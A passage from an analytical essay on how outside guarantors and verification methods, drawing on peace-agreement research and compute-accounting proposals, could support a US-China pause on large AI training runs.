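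Small differences in the yearly risk of collapse add up. A hypothetical peace with a 5% risk of collapse each year has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. Halving the yearly risk raises that chance to about 78%.

Fortna finds that stronger agreements lengthen peace, and names four measures that affect how long it lasts:

- **Demilitarised zones** keep the armies apart. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (2026) explains that a zone prevents a former enemy from massing troops at the border for a new attack, and lowers the risk of accidental clashes.
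- **Peacekeeping** puts outside soldiers or observers on the ground.
- **Joint commissions** give officials from both sides a place to settle disputes about incidents before they grow.
- **Explicit third-party guarantees** commit an outsider to uphold the ceasefire.

Three of the four measures therefore involve something other than a promise to punish. The evidence comes from a few dozen ceasefires, and governments tend to adopt these measures together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. A designer can reasonably conclude that the package helps, but not that the explicit guarantee accounts for most of the effect.

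Researchers disagree even about whether the package as a whole makes peace last longer. Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, expanded Fortna's data to cover ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and added other possible causes. In their analysis, the strength of the agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Peace lasted longer when a foreign power had replaced the defeated side's government, although this effect faded over time if the new rulers were puppets.

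Their longer period includes the settlements after the First World War, some of which were detailed but failed badly, which may explain part of the disagreement. The finding about new governments also points to a limit on what agreements can do. If peace depends mostly on who governs the other country, as the type shift problem suggests, a guarantor of an AI pause has no acceptable way to bring it about. It is plausible that guarantees help between states, but less certain than Walter's table makes it look.

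### Whether guarantors pick the easy cases

Outsiders choose where to get involved. Their guarantees will look more effective than they are if they choose disputes that would have stayed quiet anyway, and less effective if they go where the danger is greatest.

The distortion can be large. Consider an invented example with 100 easy ceasefires and 100 hard ones. Without a guarantee, 70% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones last. A guarantee raises each rate by 20 percentage points.

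| Where guarantors go | Guaranteed ceasefires that last | Other ceasefires that last | Apparent effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 easy cases, 20 hard | 82% | 38% | +44 points |
| 20 easy cases, 80 hard | 58% | 62% | −4 points |

The guarantee has the same true effect in both rows, but someone comparing only the totals would conclude that it was highly effective in one and slightly harmful in the other.

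Fortna deals with this by controlling for factors that make peace easier or harder from the start, including how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was and the two sides' relative strength. She then tests whether the agreement has an effect beyond these factors. Her book *Peace Time* (2004) also examines where states build strong ceasefires, and reports that they usually invest more in the hardest cases. This suggests that the second row of the table applies, where a naive comparison would make the measures look less useful than they are. Her *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* takes the same approach to civil wars, first examining where peacekeepers go, and finds that they make an important contribution to stability.

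These adjustments cover only what researchers can measure. Two governments that privately want peace may sign a detailed agreement and invite observers, then keep the peace for reasons unrelated to either. Their private wish for peace would not show up in casualty figures or army sizes. Fortna's finding about hard cases makes this problem less worrying but doesn't remove it.

Walter ran two checks of her own. She looked only at the 17 wars with talks, to avoid comparing guaranteed settlements with wars in which nobody was negotiating. She also read the histories of the individual settlements. In many cases the parties settled their political quarrels first and then held out over security, which they should not have done if guarantees were unimportant to them. This is good evidence that the parties cared about protection. It is weaker evidence about the outsiders' choices, since Britain and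 Canada may have stayed out of Uganda because they expected the accord to fail.

Selection effects could be severe for an AI agreement. A middle power asked to guarantee a pause between the United States and China would risk a quarrel with one of them, so it might well agree only if it thought a breach unlikely and expected never to have to act.

### When outside pressure wears off

A guarantor often starts as a mediator who has pushed hard for the deal. The political scientist Kyle Beardsley argued in *Agreement without Peace?* (2008) and *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011) that mediation lowers the risk of renewed conflict at first, but that the benefit fades and can reverse, especially when the mediator has used a lot of leverage. Threats and rewards can make a poor bargain attractive while they last, but once the mediator's attention moves elsewhere, the parties are left with terms they would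 not have chosen themselves.

The compliance condition shows how this could happen. If g stays at 100 and L at 50, and the mediator's aid raises the value of complying from 10 to 30, the required chance of detection falls from 0.60 to 0.47. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the deal holds only as long as the aid continues.

Constantin Ruhe and Iris Volg later reanalysed the evidence and challenged the claim that heavy-handed mediation harms peace in the long run. Beardsley replied in 2021, and it is best to treat the point as unsettled. There is also a difference between a rising risk and a worse result. Suppose that mediated peace has a 5% chance of failing in the first year and 10% in each later year, while unmediated peace has a 30% chance and then 6%. More of the mediated agreements would still be alive for the first seven years, and the two groups would draw level only in the eighth.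 (These figures are invented too.)

For a twelve-month pause, the early benefit of an outside guarantee may be most of what matters. The danger is that the guarantor loses interest before the pause ends, perhaps after an election, or that the parties expect it to.

The effect of outside pressure may also depend on its type. Pechenkina's *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (2020) compared ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 that had outside pressure with the most similar ones that did not, to account for outsiders choosing which wars to get involved in. Military pressure was associated with longer peace, and diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown. Economic pressure had no effect in the long run.

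This is discouraging because no outsider will use military force against either AI power, which leaves only diplomatic and economic tools. But Pechenkina studied pressure on countries to stop fighting, whereas a guarantor would penalize a specific breach, under terms both parties had accepted when they signed. Such a penalty could work better than sanctions aimed at forcing an unwilling government into a deal, though it would be unwise to assume so if the penalty is small or depends on several countries agreeing to act.

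### Egypt and Israel in Sinai

Egypt and Israel fought four large wars between 1948 and 1973 and have not fought one since. The United States was closely involved in keeping the peace that followed, which makes this one of the better examples of an outsider helping two hostile states avoid war while both kept powerful armies.

An earlier arrangement had failed. United Nations troops were stationed in the Sinai Peninsula, the desert between Egypt and Israel, from the late 1950s, but only with Egypt's consent. In May 1967 President Gamal Abdel Nasser told them to leave. They did, and war broke out within weeks. The political scientist Dan Lindley points out that the expulsion signalled Egypt's aggressive intent and so helped Israel prepare. Expelling a monitor can therefore serve as a warning, and an AI agreement could use this by treating the expulsion of inspectors as a breach in itself.

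After the 1973 war, Egypt and Israel separated their armies in stages. Under a 1975 agreement, Israel withdrew from two strategic mountain passes in Sinai through which either army could launch a surprise attack. Up to 200 American civilians ran watch stations and sensors around the passes and reported what they found to both governments. Egypt and Israel also each kept their own surveillance station, so neither had to rely entirely on the Americans.

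The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel returned all of Sinai to Egypt and limited the forces that either side could keep near the border. In the strip closest to Israel, Egypt could station only civilian police. The treaty provided for a United Nations force to monitor these limits, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council prevented it. The United States, Egypt and Israel created the Multinational Force and Observers instead, which began work in April 1982. It observes and reports, and has never been large enough to stop either army.

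The observers did the job that inspectors would do in an AI agreement, and the United States was the guarantor. President Jimmy Carter wrote to the leaders of Egypt and Israel that if either broke the treaty, the United States would consult them and take whatever action it considered appropriate. This promise was vague and set no penalty or deadline, but American aid gave it more weight. Both countries became leading recipients of aid after the treaty, and Egypt has received about $1.3 billion a year in military aid for decades. The aid made peace more valuable to both countries, and each could lose it by breaking the treaty.

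It is hard to say how much of the peace this explains. Egypt had recovered its land, and Israel no longer faced its strongest Arab opponent, so both had good reasons to keep the treaty without any help. The outsider also never left, and its aid has continued for more than forty years, so Sinai offers little evidence about Beardsley's worry.

Pairing shared inspection with national surveillance should transfer fairly well to AI, and so should the practice of agreeing on exceptions. Egypt has at times sent more troops into Sinai than the treaty allows to fight militants, often with Israel's consent. A training pause will need a similar procedure, for instance when a company wants to exceed the limit for a medical model.

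Two features of the Sinai case do not carry over to AI agreements. First, the peninsula is roughly 200 kilometres wide in the north, so an army needs time to cross it and can be seen doing so. Data centres have no comparable buffer between them, and training can begin without any visible movement. Second, both parties badly wanted American weapons and money, which gave the United States leverage that an AI guarantor would probably lack.

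### Whether an AI pause is a truce or a disarmament

A pause that only stops large training runs looks like a truce between states because the chips, data centres, engineers and know-how all remain in place. If the leading power in the example agreement discovers on day 60 that its rival has been training in secret since day 1, it can start its own run the next day. With 100,000 chips each, the rival would finish on day 116 and the leader about 60 days later. The leader would not be helpless, but it would have lost time and, if the rival's model was much better, perhaps its six-month lead.

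On Walter's account, parties in that position can do much of their own enforcing, and a guarantor adds a modest amount. That conclusion changes if one side can gain an irreversible advantage within sixty days. The victim would then be like a rebel army that kept its rifles but lost the war before it could use them. How much a guarantor adds therefore depends more on breakout time than on how much hardware each side keeps.

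A stricter agreement would be closer to disarmament. If the parties had to destroy chips, close chip factories or break up research teams, a victim of cheating might need years to recover. Long pauses could have a similar but milder effect, as specialists leave and equipment ages. The party with fewer ways to rebuild would then have strong reasons to demand an outside guarantee before starting.

Walter found that letting former enemies keep weapons that the other side could see made them feel safer and more willing to carry out the treaty. By analogy, a pause might be easier to sign if both sides kept their chips in known places. But while those chips would let an honest party respond quickly to a violation, they would also let a dishonest party commit one.

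The largest gap in the evidence is the absence of great powers among the guaranteed parties. None of Walter's six settlements involved one. The Korean armistice of 1953 is probably the closest ceasefire to the AI case, because American and Chinese forces had fought on opposite sides and commanders of both signed it. It created a demilitarised zone and barred each side from building up its weapons in Korea. Inspectors from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia were to check the ports where new weapons might arrive.

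No outsider could punish the United States or China for breaking these terms. Each side accused the other of violating the freeze on new weapons. The American-led command stopped the inspections in the south in 1956 and announced a year later that it no longer considered itself bound by the freeze. The demilitarised zone still exists, but an AI pause would be more like the freeze, which lasted four years.

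## Deciding what the guarantor is to do

The four countries that inspected Korea's ports had agreed to look for new weapons and report them, but nobody had agreed to act on the reports. The parties to an AI agreement could ask an outsider to take on a similar duty, or a lighter or heavier one. A heavier duty gives the parties more protection, but fewer outsiders will accept it. It isn't always needed, because even an outsider with no power to punish can remove some obstacles to a deal.

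### From reporting to enforcement

*Window for Peace* (Dwyer 2017) sorts the guarantees outsiders give in civil wars into three types, by what the outsider will do. All three concern steps, such as disarming, that leave a party exposed if the other side cheats.

The lightest is a transparency guarantee, under which the outsider watches whether the parties take those steps and reports what it sees. The United Nations gave one in Angola in 1991 and a similar one in Mozambique in 1992. The war in Mozambique ended, while the one in Angola resumed. In an AI agreement, the outsider would be an inspector rather than a guarantor, because its only duty would be to report to both governments how much compute each large data centre was using. If a data centre ran at full load for ninety days, the outsider would tell both governments but would not have to do anything more.

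With a support guarantee, the outsider does some of the work of carrying out the agreement. A later United Nations mission in Angola, for example, was to help set up the areas where disarmed fighters would live. In an AI agreement, the outsider would install and run the monitoring equipment, keep the records and handle requests for exceptions. This matters most where neither side would accept readings from equipment that the other maintains. It still depends on the parties' cooperation, because either one can refuse to let the technicians in.

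An enforcement guarantee commits the outsider to making the parties comply, by force if necessary. The United Nations mission sent to Liberia in 2003 had such a mandate. The comparison with AI is weaker here because troops can disarm a rebel army, but no outsider will send them to switch off a data centre in the United States or China. An AI guarantor could only impose penalties and leave it to the offender to stop.

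Dwyer notes that an enforcement mission needs the consent of at least one party to begin but can continue if that consent is withdrawn. Penalties applied from outside a country, such as trade restrictions or the forfeiture of assets held elsewhere, can also continue without its consent. But inspectors inside the country need its continued consent, as Nasser showed when he told the United Nations troops to leave Sinai.

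Support and enforcement both include transparency, since an outsider cannot help with a task or enforce it without knowing whether the parties are doing it. An AI agreement that provides for penalties therefore first needs to give the guarantor a reliable source of facts about compliance.

Dwyer also distinguishes giving a guarantee from fulfilling it. A mission may arrive late, or with fewer people or a weaker mandate than the outsider promised, and observers who arrive may fail to observe. Similarly, a promised penalty could go unimposed if it needs a new parliamentary vote after each breach.

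### Who has given which guarantee

Dwyer counted 138 guarantees in civil wars between 1989 and 2014.

| Guarantor | Transparency | Support | Enforcement | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Nations | 19 | 33 | 12 | 64 |
| Regional organisations | 21 | 7 | 28 | 56 |
| Individual states | 7 | 1 | 10 | 18 |

More than half of the United Nations' guarantees were for support, while regional organisations and states tended towards enforcement. Dwyer attributes this to their different capabilities. The United Nations has long experience running complicated missions, and many regional organisations can draw on their members' troops more quickly. Military spending by a state or by a regional organisation's members had no clear effect on whether that state or organisation gave a guarantee. When a mandate combined several types, Dwyer counted only the heaviest, so monitoring was more common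 than the table shows.

These are counts of promises, so they do not measure which type works best. An AI agreement also cannot simply copy the pattern. The Security Council authorises United Nations missions, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so neither need fear enforcement by the Council. The regional organisations' advantage is their soldiers, who would be of little use for an AI agreement. But outsiders tend to promise what they already know how to do, and this probably does carry over. A body that employs chip engineers is a more natural candidate for running meters than for imposing tariffs.

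Outsiders gave 79 of the 138 guarantees before the parties signed a peace agreement, and 21 of those before direct negotiations began. Dwyer suggests that some were meant to encourage the parties to negotiate or sign. An outsider could likewise announce how it would guarantee an AI pause before Washington and Beijing agree on the terms.

The guarantor might reasonably wait for a serious draft, though. When the parties had signed an agreement, each additional provision raised the odds of a guarantee by about 3%. Dwyer takes a detailed agreement as a sign that the parties really want to settle. Walter, by contrast, found that outsiders step in to compensate for thin agreements.

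### How an outsider without power can help

In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) compare an arbitrator, who can impose a settlement, with a mediator, who can only recommend one. In their model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and fighting destroys part of it. Each side is either strong or weak and knows its own strength but not its rival's. A strong side sometimes fights because it hopes its rival is weak.

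Suppose fighting shrinks the prize from 1 to 0.8 and each side has a 60% chance of being strong. Two equally matched sides would get 0.4 each from a war. A strong side would get 0.7 against a weak one, which would get 0.1. These numbers are invented, but the results below follow from the paper's formulas. A strong side that doesn't know whether its rival is strong expects 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52 from fighting, so it will turn down an equal split, which would give it only 0.5.

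The arbitrator asks each side in private how strong it is. A weak side is tempted to claim strength, because strong sides get better terms. To discourage this, the arbitrator sometimes has to walk away when both sides claim to be strong, and war follows. The best scheme for these numbers works like this:

- Two sides that report the same strength get an equal split, except that the arbitrator walks away from two strong sides 56% of the time.
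- If one side is strong and the other weak, the strong side gets 0.63 and the weak side 0.37.

War then breaks out only between two strong sides, and the overall risk is 0.36 × 0.56, or 20%.

A mediator cannot use the same scheme, because a strong side offered 0.63 would realise that its rival was weak, reject the offer and fight for 0.7. So when one side is strong and the other weak, the mediator recommends 0.7 for the strong side two-thirds of the time and an equal split the rest of the time, which still gives the strong side 0.63 on average.

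A strong side accepts the equal split because the mediator also recommends that split to pairs of strong sides. When a strong side receives it, the chance that its rival is weak is one in three. Fighting is then worth ⅓ × 0.7 + ⅔ × 0.4 = 0.5, exactly what the mediator has offered. The mediator walks away from two strong sides as often as the arbitrator did, so the risk of war is again 20%. Hörner and colleagues prove that, in their model, the mediator and the arbitrator do equally well whatever the numbers.

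Face-to-face talks do worse here, with a 30% risk of war at best, because there is no mediator to keep each side's secrets. A weak side that admits its weakness directly to a strong rival will always get the worse terms, so it has more reason to lie.

For an AI pause, "strength" could be how well a state expects to do in an unrestrained race, and the "split" could be the limits each side accepts. A trailing power might tell a mediator that its next chips were late, though it would never tell the leading power, and the mediator could take this into account without revealing it. But the mediator could not easily also publish detailed reports on that power's data centres, because governments will not confide in a body whose job is to disclose what it learns. This is a reason to give mediation and inspection to different institutions, or at least to different staff.

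For this to work, the mediator must be willing to walk away, because without that commitment mediation may do no better than direct talks. The political scientist Andrew Kydd objected to earlier models of this kind in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), arguing that a mediator who wants peace will not provoke a conflict after learning enough to prevent one. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues reply in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (2019) that mediators build reputations for sticking to their rules. A mediator they interviewed, who had worked on disputes connected with the Bosnian war, confirmed the value of a credible threat to quit. They also show that the scheme still works if there is a small chance that the mediator will be unable to leave. Kydd's objection still seems strong for AI, where a mediator might believe that walking away risked a catastrophe.

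Whether a mediator helps also depends on what the sides are hiding. Fey and Ramsay found that a mediator who shuttles between the parties does no better than direct talks. Hörner and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and their own to the kind of secret. In Fey and Ramsay's model, each side hides how costly war would be for itself, whereas in *Mediation and Peace* it hides how likely it is to win, which also affects what its rival can expect from fighting. By analogy, a mediator could help when governments conceal how capable their models are, but less when they conceal how much economic pain they would bear.

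The larger limit is that the model ends when both sides accept the recommendation, so neither can accept its share and then demand more a year later. In a twelve-month pause, each party has to keep refraining from training long after it signs, and its reasons for complying may change.

A mediator also cannot solve Powell's commitment problem. Both sides already know that the rising state can't credibly offer enough, so the mediator has nothing useful to reveal or conceal. Its recommendation doesn't change what a side would gain by cheating later or lose if caught. An arbitrator with lasting power to punish could increase that loss. The finding that mediators match arbitrators therefore applies to getting a pause signed, and a designer should not assume it holds for keeping one in force.

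### When talks encourage a build-up

Meirowitz and colleagues add an earlier stage in which each side secretly decides whether to arm. The prospect of war discourages arming, so talks that make war less likely also make arming more attractive.

Using the same numbers, suppose that arming lowers a side's payoff by 0.14. Without talks, each side arms with probability 0.60, and war follows whenever both have armed, which is 36% of the time. Now suppose that direct talks let two armed sides settle one time in sixteen. If arming stayed at 60%, the risk of war would fall to about 34%.

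But it would not stay there. At this cost, arming breaks even when an armed side has a 60% chance of ending up at war. Talks initially push that chance below 60%, so each side arms more often until the chance returns to 60%. Each side then arms with probability 0.64, and the overall risk of war is 0.64 × 0.60, or 38%, which is higher than it would have been without the talks.

Confidential mediation, as Hörner and colleagues describe it, avoids this trap. The mediator gives strong sides no more, on average, than they could get by fighting, and gives weak sides better terms than direct talks would, so a side loses less by staying weak. With the numbers above, each side arms about 53% of the time, and the risk of war falls to 25%. Meirowitz and colleagues show that a mediator who cares only about settling the dispute at hand does as well as one who is also told to discourage arming, provided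 that neither can pay or punish the parties.

For AI, the equivalent of secret arming would be hoarding chips or rushing through a large training run before negotiations begin, to bargain from a stronger position. The warning applies to the dialogue between Washington and Beijing because that dialogue is direct, but it applies much less while the two governments are not discussing limits on training. A designer could reduce the incentive by measuring each side's position from a date before the talks were announced.

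The warning is not a forecast, because the central proof covers only moderate arming costs, a narrow range from about 0.133 to 0.15 with these numbers. The proof also assumes that arming is secret, while large data centres are hard to hide completely. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections would increase or reduce arming.

### Using an ally as a go-between

The mediator in these models knows only what the parties tell it. A real mediator often has its own intelligence or contacts, but must then persuade the parties to believe what it reports. Kydd reaches different conclusions about which mediators will be believed, depending on whether the message is a threat or a reassurance.

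His 2003 article concerns threats. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri, Argentina's leader, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig's sympathies were with Britain, and he would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999, by contrast, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. Russia was known to favour Serbia, so its warning of a NATO ground invasion was believable. (Some scholars doubt that fear of an invasion decided the matter.)

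A neutral mediator has a problem similar to Haig's. If it wants only to avoid war, it will tell each side that the other is ready to fight, whether or not this is true, because frightened sides make concessions. Both sides know this and will ignore the warning. Kydd concludes that a warning is credible only from a mediator that partly shares the listener's preferences and so would not recommend a needless concession.

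The mediator can also be too partisan, and advise against a concession that the listener would want to make if it knew the facts. With Kydd's illustrative values, the formulas require the mediator to care between about 78% and 138% as much as the listener does about the issue in dispute. In support, Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that challengers did worse when they were allied with the mediator. Kydd admits that powerful mediators may have achieved this with rewards and threats rather than information. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, suggest that a democratic government can also be credible because its own press might expose it if it lies.

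*When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) considers two sides that might cooperate but fear exploitation, as in a trust dilemma, and a mediator that knows something about whether each can be trusted. A mediator that cares only about cooperation will vouch for both sides regardless of what it knows, so they learn nothing from its assurances. Kydd finds that to build trust in a single encounter, the mediator must care about the issue, prefer a moderate outcome and not be too averse to conflict.

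An earlier draft, *The Honest Broker* (2005), explains why. The mediator has to prefer both sides refusing to cooperate over one exploiting the other, or it will always be tempted to reassure the victim. If the mediator expects to work again, a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias. In the draft's repeated version, nobody hires a mediator again after it has vouched for a side that then cheats.

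These results suggest that an ally of one side can play only a limited role. In the example agreement, an ally of the leading power could tell the leader that the trailing power would walk out unless the limit on training runs was lowered, and the leader might well believe it. The ally could also tell the leader honestly whether the trailing power seemed trustworthy, since the ally would not want the leader to be cheated. But it could not convincingly assure the trailing power that the leader would comply. The trailing power would need to hear that from its own ally, or from an outsider with a record of reporting unwelcome facts about both sides.

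The countries that most fear an AI catastrophe may be the most eager to help, but on Kydd's argument they are poorly placed to reassure either side. If a go-between would report no violations whatever it found, its report should not make a government more confident that its rival is complying. A useful test is therefore whether the go-between would rather see the pause collapse than let one side cheat unnoticed. Giving both parties the underlying measurements would make them less dependent on the go-between's word.

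### Matching the duty to the fear

Governments expect cheating for different reasons, and no single duty for the guarantor addresses them all. Reporting is enough if each side would comply once it knew what the other was doing. If governments fear what a future government or a stronger rival might do, they need consequences that last even after the guarantor loses interest. Beardsley's worry about outside pressure was that this interest fades.

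| Fear | Duty that addresses it | In the example agreement | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown conduct: a rival may be training in secret | Transparency, with support where neither side trusts the other's equipment | An outsider runs the meters in large data centres and gives the readings to both governments | Sites that nobody has declared or found |
| Changed intentions: a new leader may abandon the deal | Enforcement, with penalties fixed at signing | A party that leaves in month five pays the penalty, whoever is in office | A leader who thinks the gain is worth the penalty |
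| Shifting power: a rival may become too strong to restrain | Enforcement that continues after the pause, with support for a gradual restart | An outsider checks that both sides resume training in agreed steps, and penalises any that jump ahead | A shift so large that no available penalty outweighs it |

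## Establishing what can be verified

Before a guarantor can penalise a party, it has to establish that the party broke the agreement. Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping its promises. With present methods, inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre. They would find it much harder to learn what those chips had computed, and harder still to show that no undeclared data centres exist.

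In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement.

| What states might agree to do | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips, or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
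| Detect AI emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI in weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The example agreement belongs in the fourth row. The estimates rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that many small data centres can train a model together almost as efficiently as a large one, and that states will want to check even secret military computing. A pause that required less certainty might be workable sooner.

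### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two claims. The first is that the computing a party has declared complies with the rules. The second is that the party has no undeclared computing that it could use to break them, whether in hidden data centres, in scattered collections of chips or in unexplained hours at known sites. It is simplest for a guarantor to group the unexplained hours with the declared sites, because inspectors know where to look.

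A party that cheats will prefer the route where it is less likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden runs at declared sites but only 40% at hidden ones (these numbers are invented). In the earlier example, where the gain from cheating was 100, a party complied only if the chance of detection was at least 60%. The chance at a hidden site is only 40%, so the party cheats there, and better monitoring at declared sites would not deter it.

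But building in secret is slow and expensive. If this halves the gain from cheating to 50, the required chance of detection falls to (50 − 10)/(50 + 50), or 0.40. Monitoring the declared sites therefore helps even against a hidden one, because it leaves the cheat only the slower, more expensive option.

### Accounting for chips and their time

Verifying a limit on large training runs starts with an inventory. Inspectors visit each declared data centre, count the chips, and set up cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say this could begin immediately, but it requires the host government and the operator to let the inspectors in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, separates the questions of where a chip is, who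 is using it and what for. An inventory mostly shows where the chips are.

Outside observation, such as satellite photography of a large data centre and its power supply, requires no permission. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts (an invented but realistic figure), 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts, which exceeds the average draw of 100,000 American homes. Harack and colleagues expect such methods to reveal the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power, but not to give reliable detail about what the computers are doing.

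To check how an operator used its chips, a verifier needs the operator's records. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, notes that American, European and Chinese rules already require some self-reporting by developers, but that this does not replace outside oversight. In compute accounting, the operator lists what its chips did, the verifier checks the list, and the two work out whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a violation.

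In the example agreement, a forbidden run takes about 11.6 million chip-days. The share of chip time that the operator has to explain depends on how many chips it has:

| Declared chips (invented) | Chip-days in twelve months | Share that must be explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 36.5 million | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | 365 million | 97% |
| 5,000,000 | 1,825 million | 99.4% |

The accounting has to become more precise as a country's stock of chips grows. If power readings can be used to estimate the work done by a million chips to within 5%, the error over a year could be as much as 18 million chip-days, enough to hide a forbidden run. The totals also have to cover the whole country, because an operator might divide one run among several sites.

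Checking the records takes less work than one might expect. The verifier can choose a few pieces of declared work at random and run them again to see whether the results match. Suppose that a data centre with 100,000 chips divides its records into pieces of 1,000 chip-days, and the verifier re-runs one piece in 2,000. A forbidden run would put false entries in about 11,600 pieces. The chance that the verifier picks at least one of them is

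1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^11,600 ≈ 99.7%

The re-runs would take about 18,000 chip-days a year, which 50 chips could handle. Even if half of the false entries passed the test, the chance of catching the run would be about 94%.

The small sample is enough because the forbidden run is so large. It is harder to make sure that a false record fails the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting deceptive code and data as an open research problem. Repeating the same calculation can also give slightly different results, so the test has to tolerate small differences without letting real violations through.

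### Telling training from permitted work

In the earlier dispute, the trailing power said its chips were answering users' questions, which the agreement allows, so ninety days at full load did not prove a breach. Scher and Thiergart think electricity use alone is unlikely to settle such a dispute against a determined state.

The traffic between chips is more informative, because chips that train a model together have to exchange a great deal of data. One option is to record this traffic with a network tap that both sides have vetted, so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. Another is to restrict the traffic physically. In Scher and Thiergart's example, groups of 128 chips have fast connections within the group but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry answers to users but not the data that a large training run would need. The verifier would then have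 to inspect the equipment but not any code.

The hardware could also provide evidence itself. A chip with the right security features could keep a protected log of its work, or sign a statement of which program it ran. It could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres from the server. All this depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret, even from its owner, which may be a government with the skill and time to extract it.

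Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor fitted beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory so that inspectors could compare them with the declared work, and it could control which other chips the AI chip connected to.

Re-running declared work could also expose the data and code, which are valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center", whose hardware and software both sides have examined. In the example agreement, the trailing power would send the selected work there encrypted, the machines would re-run it, and the leading power would learn only whether the results matched. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, explains the principle that one party can run agreed code on its private data and prove the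 result is valid, while the other party sees only the result.

An outside state could be a useful host for the centre, which could be small if 50 chips were enough. But Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Each side would have to believe that its rival had not tampered with any of the machines, including during manufacture.

### How ready the methods are

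Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters combined with re-computation. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could provide meaningful evidence on its own. But they expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

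| Method | Who must cooperate | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Host government and operator | Could begin immediately |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Staff, with protection from their government | Need little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Operator | Likely to need only minor changes to existing technology |
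| Secure processor beside the chip | Operator and equipment makers | One version could take less than two years to design and test |
| Re-running declared work | Operator, plus a trusted cluster | Engineers are building a pilot, but important research problems remain |
| Security features inside the chip | Chipmaker and operator | Some exist, but insecure chips may need replacing |

Most of these estimates come from Scher and Thiergart and from Baker and colleagues, so they are more than a year old. Engineers have since begun to build prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's work on a re-computation system with network taps on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another start-up, Lucid Computing, has equipped racks of servers for a government-funded team to attack, and the team publishes the failures as well as the successes.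 The field needs this kind of work, but a method that works on one rack may not work in a data centre with thousands of racks.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, is also cautious. The researchers, who come from the US, China and elsewhere, discuss verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say only that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing. They recommend turning policy goals into concrete claims that someone can check. It is encouraging that researchers from both countries could agree on this much, though their agreement commits neither government.

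If Washington and Beijing signed a twelve-month pause in early 2027, inspectors could count chips, watch doors, measure power and talk to staff, but they probably could not prove to both sides' satisfaction what every large data centre had computed. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The parties could also choose rules that are easier to check. For example, they might switch some of their chips off for the year, since an idle chip uses hardly any power and its owner has no workload to explain. They would have to weigh the extra certainty against the permitted uses of AI they would give up.

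### Why undeclared sites are harder

An honest government can open a declared data centre and show what its chips have done, but it has no comparable way to show that it owns no hidden data centres. It can only let others search for them, and the searchers can never be sure they have looked everywhere.

Suppose the leading power thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a hidden site. If a satellite search that would detect half of such sites finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 5.3%. If a search that would detect 95% of them finds nothing, it falls to about 0.6%. Repeating the first search may not help much, because a site that satellites missed once could be one that they cannot identify.

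Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could record the chips as they leave the factory and keep track of them afterwards. In the example agreement, about 32,000 chips working all year could complete a forbidden run, so inspectors would need to be confident that fewer than that were missing. If the country had 2 million chips, the inventory could be wrong by no more than 1.6%.

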